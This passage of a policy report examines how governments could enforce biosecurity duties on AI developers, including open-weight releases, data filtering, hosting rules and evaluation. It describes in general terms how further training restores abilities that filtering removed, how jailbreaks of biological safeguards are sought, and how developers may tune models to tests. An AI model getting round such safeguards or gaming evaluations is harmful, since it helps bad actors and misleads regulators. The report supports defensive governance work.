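A similar standard for a general-purpose model might limit how often its safeguards fail against experts and how often they obstruct legitimate work. To use invented numbers, a regulator could require that independent experts working for 500 hours get useful help on no more than 5 of 100 secret test tasks, and that the model answer at least 98 percent of harmless questions from verified biologists. An auditor could test whether a model meets these limits, but nobody yet knows whether 5 failures in 100 would be few enough.

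Coverage is harder to carry over from DNA synthesis to AI. A DNA provider that does not screen still has to make each order, and it usually has a record of the customer. Any number of people can get help from a capable open-weight model on their own computers, with no record of their use. Good safeguards on 80 percent of capable models might therefore achieve little if one of the others is just as capable and free to download.

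### When anyone can copy the model

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor users, withdraw access or check what the model produces. Chan and colleagues conclude that any safeguard relying on the developer's control then becomes unenforceable. A court could still fine the developer but could not recall the copies. Of the 57 leading biological tools in the analysis by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Chan and colleagues suspect that developers often default to openness without assessing the risk.

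Openness also has benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, mentions spreading power and letting outsiders do safety research. A ban on open-weight models would lose both, so most proposals focus on what developers do before release and on the services that distribute models afterwards.

#### Testing before release

A duty to test before release is fairly easy to enforce, because it applies to an identifiable developer at a definite time. The EU already imposes this duty on developers of the largest open-weight models, which its exemption for open models does not cover.

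A model that will be released has to pass a stricter test than one that stays on the company's computers. The Singapore agenda recommends a worst-case assessment, in which testers examine what the model could do if someone trained it further for a harmful purpose. A regulator would have to decide how much skill, money and time to assume that person has. Nobody could correct too low an assumption after release, but if the regulator assumed the resources of a government laboratory, nearly every capable model might fail.

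#### Filtering the training data

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data appears to be the most durable safeguard for open-weight models so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained on filtered data resisted tampering more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The Singapore agenda reports that the best techniques for making a trained model "unlearn" something withstand only a fairly small amount of further training.

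There is also some evidence from biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving such proteins but affected other tasks less. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are usually more capable.

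Leaving data out of training is a durable safeguard, but further training can partly undo it. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained the genome model Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out, and restored a modest part of the missing ability. The Belfer Center reaches a harsher conclusion from similar work on the earlier Evo model, that attempts to safeguard open-source models are inadequate. Another method, weight locking, alters a model's parameters so that further training works less well. Chan and colleagues, who helped develop it, consider it only a supplement because informed attackers recovered some of the restricted abilities.

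The value of a tenfold increase in resistance depends on who is trying to undo the safeguard. If undoing it cost a hypothetical $500, raising the cost to $5,000 might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good data for the extra training may become a key bottleneck. In that case, the protection from filtering would last longer if the excluded data were also hard to obtain.

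A law could require filtering and let inspectors examine a developer's data records before release. Someone would first have to specify what to exclude.

#### Duties on hosting services

Governments could also regulate the companies that store models for download or rent out the computers that run them. Goldsmith notes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that people exchange models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, often under pseudonyms. A law might require such sites to remove a model that failed its assessment, or to verify the identity of people who download a risky one.

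The large hosting services are well known and have much to lose, so a regulator could probably enforce these duties against them. The duties would slow the spread of a model without stopping it, since people who already had copies could share them elsewhere. Rules for cloud companies would also do little to control small biological models. The downloadable version of ESM3, for example, can run on a good desktop computer. There seems to be little published evidence on how well hosting duties would work.

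### When the developer is abroad

A government can reach a foreign company if the company wants to sell in its market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules on DNA synthesis could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign providers would comply to keep American customers. IFP found at least one case of this under the 2024 framework. A German provider adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

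Market access has limits as an enforcement tool even for DNA. By IFP's count, 33 percent of gene-length providers are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. If all of them screened, coverage would be 69 percent, short of Sentinel Bio's target of 80 percent. Without China, it would be 36 percent. China has no national guidance on screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen.

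The EU's proposed Biotech Act would add another large market with serious penalties, up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. An international standard for screening orders has existed since 2024, so countries need not write their own, but Zakaria and colleagues note that no country is obliged to adopt it.

Making market access conditional on compliance works best for AI developers that sell a service. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, and the Belfer Center observes that California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian companies. A developer with European subscribers has revenue to lose, but one that gives its model away and has no staff or property in Europe could ignore a fine, and Europeans could still download the model.

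#### Could the United States and China agree?

Goldsmith argues that the United States and China should cooperate on open biological models because a pathogen made with one could harm either country. He recommends exchanging intelligence about dangerous projects and seeking common standards for laboratories that might make harmful agents. The Singapore agenda similarly calls managing open-weight models an "area of mutual interest". An unofficial dialogue that included American and Chinese experts has produced a joint statement on AI and biology, which officials could build on.

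The two countries could struggle to reach an agreement despite their shared interests. Mehta and Hopkins report that mistrust can discourage them from sharing information, even about suspicious DNA customers. Chan and colleagues add that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, has no system for verifying compliance. They think verification would be harder for models than for nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count.

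An agreement about releasing models might be more realistic than one about research, because a country can hide the training of a model but not its public release. If two governments promised not to openly release models above some level of biological ability, each could download and test the other's published models. The tests would come too late to stop the first violation, but they would reveal who had broken the agreement.

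### Small groups that build biological models

Many biological AI models come from university groups or small companies that no law on frontier AI covers. The number of models is growing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

Thresholds based on computing power are a poor way to find the risky ones. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. At roughly six operations per parameter for each unit, its training took:

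6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2 was trained with 22 percent of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and 2 percent of California's threshold. A separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, would cover Evo 2 but not the downloadable version of ESM3. The Belfer Center therefore wants Congress to authorise rules for smaller models based on their biological abilities or training data.

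Under the EU's draft Biotech Act, as the Belfer Center describes it, an advisory group would monitor biological models throughout their use and could alert EU institutions to any that posed "biological systemic risk". This could give officials a way to notice models that fall below the thresholds, though an alert would not itself restrict a model.

#### Conditions on research funding

Research funders can impose duties on a university group however little computing power it uses. The new American screening policy already uses funding conditions to govern DNA purchases. Funders could likewise require a group to assess a biological model before publishing it, and to offer a risky model only to verified users.

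Current federal policies mostly do not place biosecurity duties on AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DNA synthesis screening policy places its duties on suppliers and customers, and the July 2026 policy on dangerous research does not cover most purely computational work. The president could probably extend these duties to AI developers who receive federal grants without a new law. This would not affect groups with private or foreign funding, and agencies would need reviewers who understand both biology and AI.

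Scientists might also resist. When Google DeepMind first offered its protein model AlphaFold 3 only through a website, researchers objected that they could not run or adapt it. The company then released the code and let eligible non-commercial researchers request the parameters. The Belfer Center describes this as weakening protections. The release is also a plausible compromise, because the company still knows who asked for the parameters and can set terms for their use.

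#### Conditions on access to data

A small group may need little money to train a model, but it still needs data. The US National Institutes of Health already restricts a large collection of human genetic data. Researchers sign agreements, need a committee's approval for the more sensitive sets, and can use the most sensitive data only on approved cloud computers. The Belfer Center wants NIH to extend this system to more of the biological data used to train AI.

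Controls on data access would work much better for new data than for old, because nobody can take back what is already public. They could still make filtering harder to undo if anyone trying to restore a missing ability had to apply for the relevant data. Legitimate researchers, however, might wait weeks for approval. The Belfer Center proposes faster access for accredited institutions, which would help established universities more than newcomers.

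### Nobody agrees on what counts as safe enough

Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure screening, a mandate could become a formality. NIST has spent several years developing such measurements for DNA screeners. There are more tests for AI models, but their results are harder to interpret.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why a test score can mislead. The model's training data may have included the questions, or its developer may have tuned it to the test. A model can solve some biological tests with simple statistical shortcuts, such as using the length of a sequence. In one study, a language model's refusals were a poor indicator of how risky its protein designs were. Hazardous information can also remain detectable inside a model that appears to have lost it.

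Safeguards can pass every test and still fail in use. If testers send 300 independent dangerous requests and the safeguards stop them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 similar requests would succeed. Real attackers would also look for weak points instead of choosing requests at random.

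Rewards for finding weaknesses are one partial remedy. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. A regulator could require such rewards and treat an unclaimed one as some evidence that the safeguards are strong. That evidence would be weak if few skilled people took part, and someone with bad intentions would have no reason to report a success.

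#### Evaluators need the developer's permission

In the United States, outside testers can usually examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The Belfer Center notes that CAISI, the federal testing body, assesses models on a voluntary basis and cannot issue binding rules. The Center also interprets the June 2026 executive order as limiting the voluntary early review to cybersecurity, which would exclude biological risks.

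An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation to test a model may get too little time, or a version that differs from the one customers will use. It may also hesitate to publish a harsh finding if it wants to be invited back. Licensed auditors with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position, as the European Commission already is when it demands information or tests a model.

Developers that fear losing trade secrets might eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that a particular model achieved a stated test result without revealing the model's parameters. Chan and colleagues caution that the method still requires a great deal of computation for large models and cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It also would not show whether the test was any good.

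Anyone can test an open-weight model thoroughly without the developer's permission, but only after its release, when it is too late to keep the model from people who might misuse it.

### Which duties could work, and when

Governments can already enforce duties about a large developer's conduct, such as publishing a framework or reporting a serious incident. They mostly need new standards to enforce duties about how well a safeguard performs.

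| Duty on an AI developer | Can a government enforce it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Yes, for the largest developers in the EU and California | Minimum content for the frameworks |
| Protect unpublished parameters | Partly | A common security standard |
| Verify users of advanced biology features | No, but fairly soon if lawmakers act | A legal duty and a rule on what proof is enough |
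| Block dangerous requests to a stated standard | No | An agreed test and pass mark |
| Test an open-weight model before release | Only for the largest models, in the EU | An agreed worst-case test, and coverage of biological models |
| Filter hazardous training data | No | A list of what to exclude, and inspections |
| Monitor users of a published model | Probably never | Any control over the copies |

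User verification is the best candidate for an early new duty, because an inspector can check whether a company verified its users without deciding how dangerous its model is. Developers could also draw on the DNA industry's work on customer verification. IFP reports that two organisations are drafting a minimum standard for verifying DNA customers, and that Sentinel Bio supports work on a credential that researchers could use with both DNA providers and AI platforms. With a shared credential, a biologist would prove her legitimacy only once, and small companies would not each need their own system.

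The duty to test open-weight models is more urgent than its place in the table suggests, because a release cannot be undone. Lawmakers could require a documented worst-case assessment now and add a pass mark later. Until they added one, a developer could still publish a model despite a worrying result, but it would be doing so knowingly, and the assessment could be used as evidence in court.

For models already in circulation, governments can act only on the other things a person would need, such as data, DNA and laboratory services. DNA screening may also become less effective. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough, because of new ways to assemble short pieces of DNA. They added that many current screening methods may be inadequate without updates because of what AI agents can now do, and that screening could one day prove less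 robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is also starting work on securing contract and automated laboratories, and on ways to report signs of misuse to the police.
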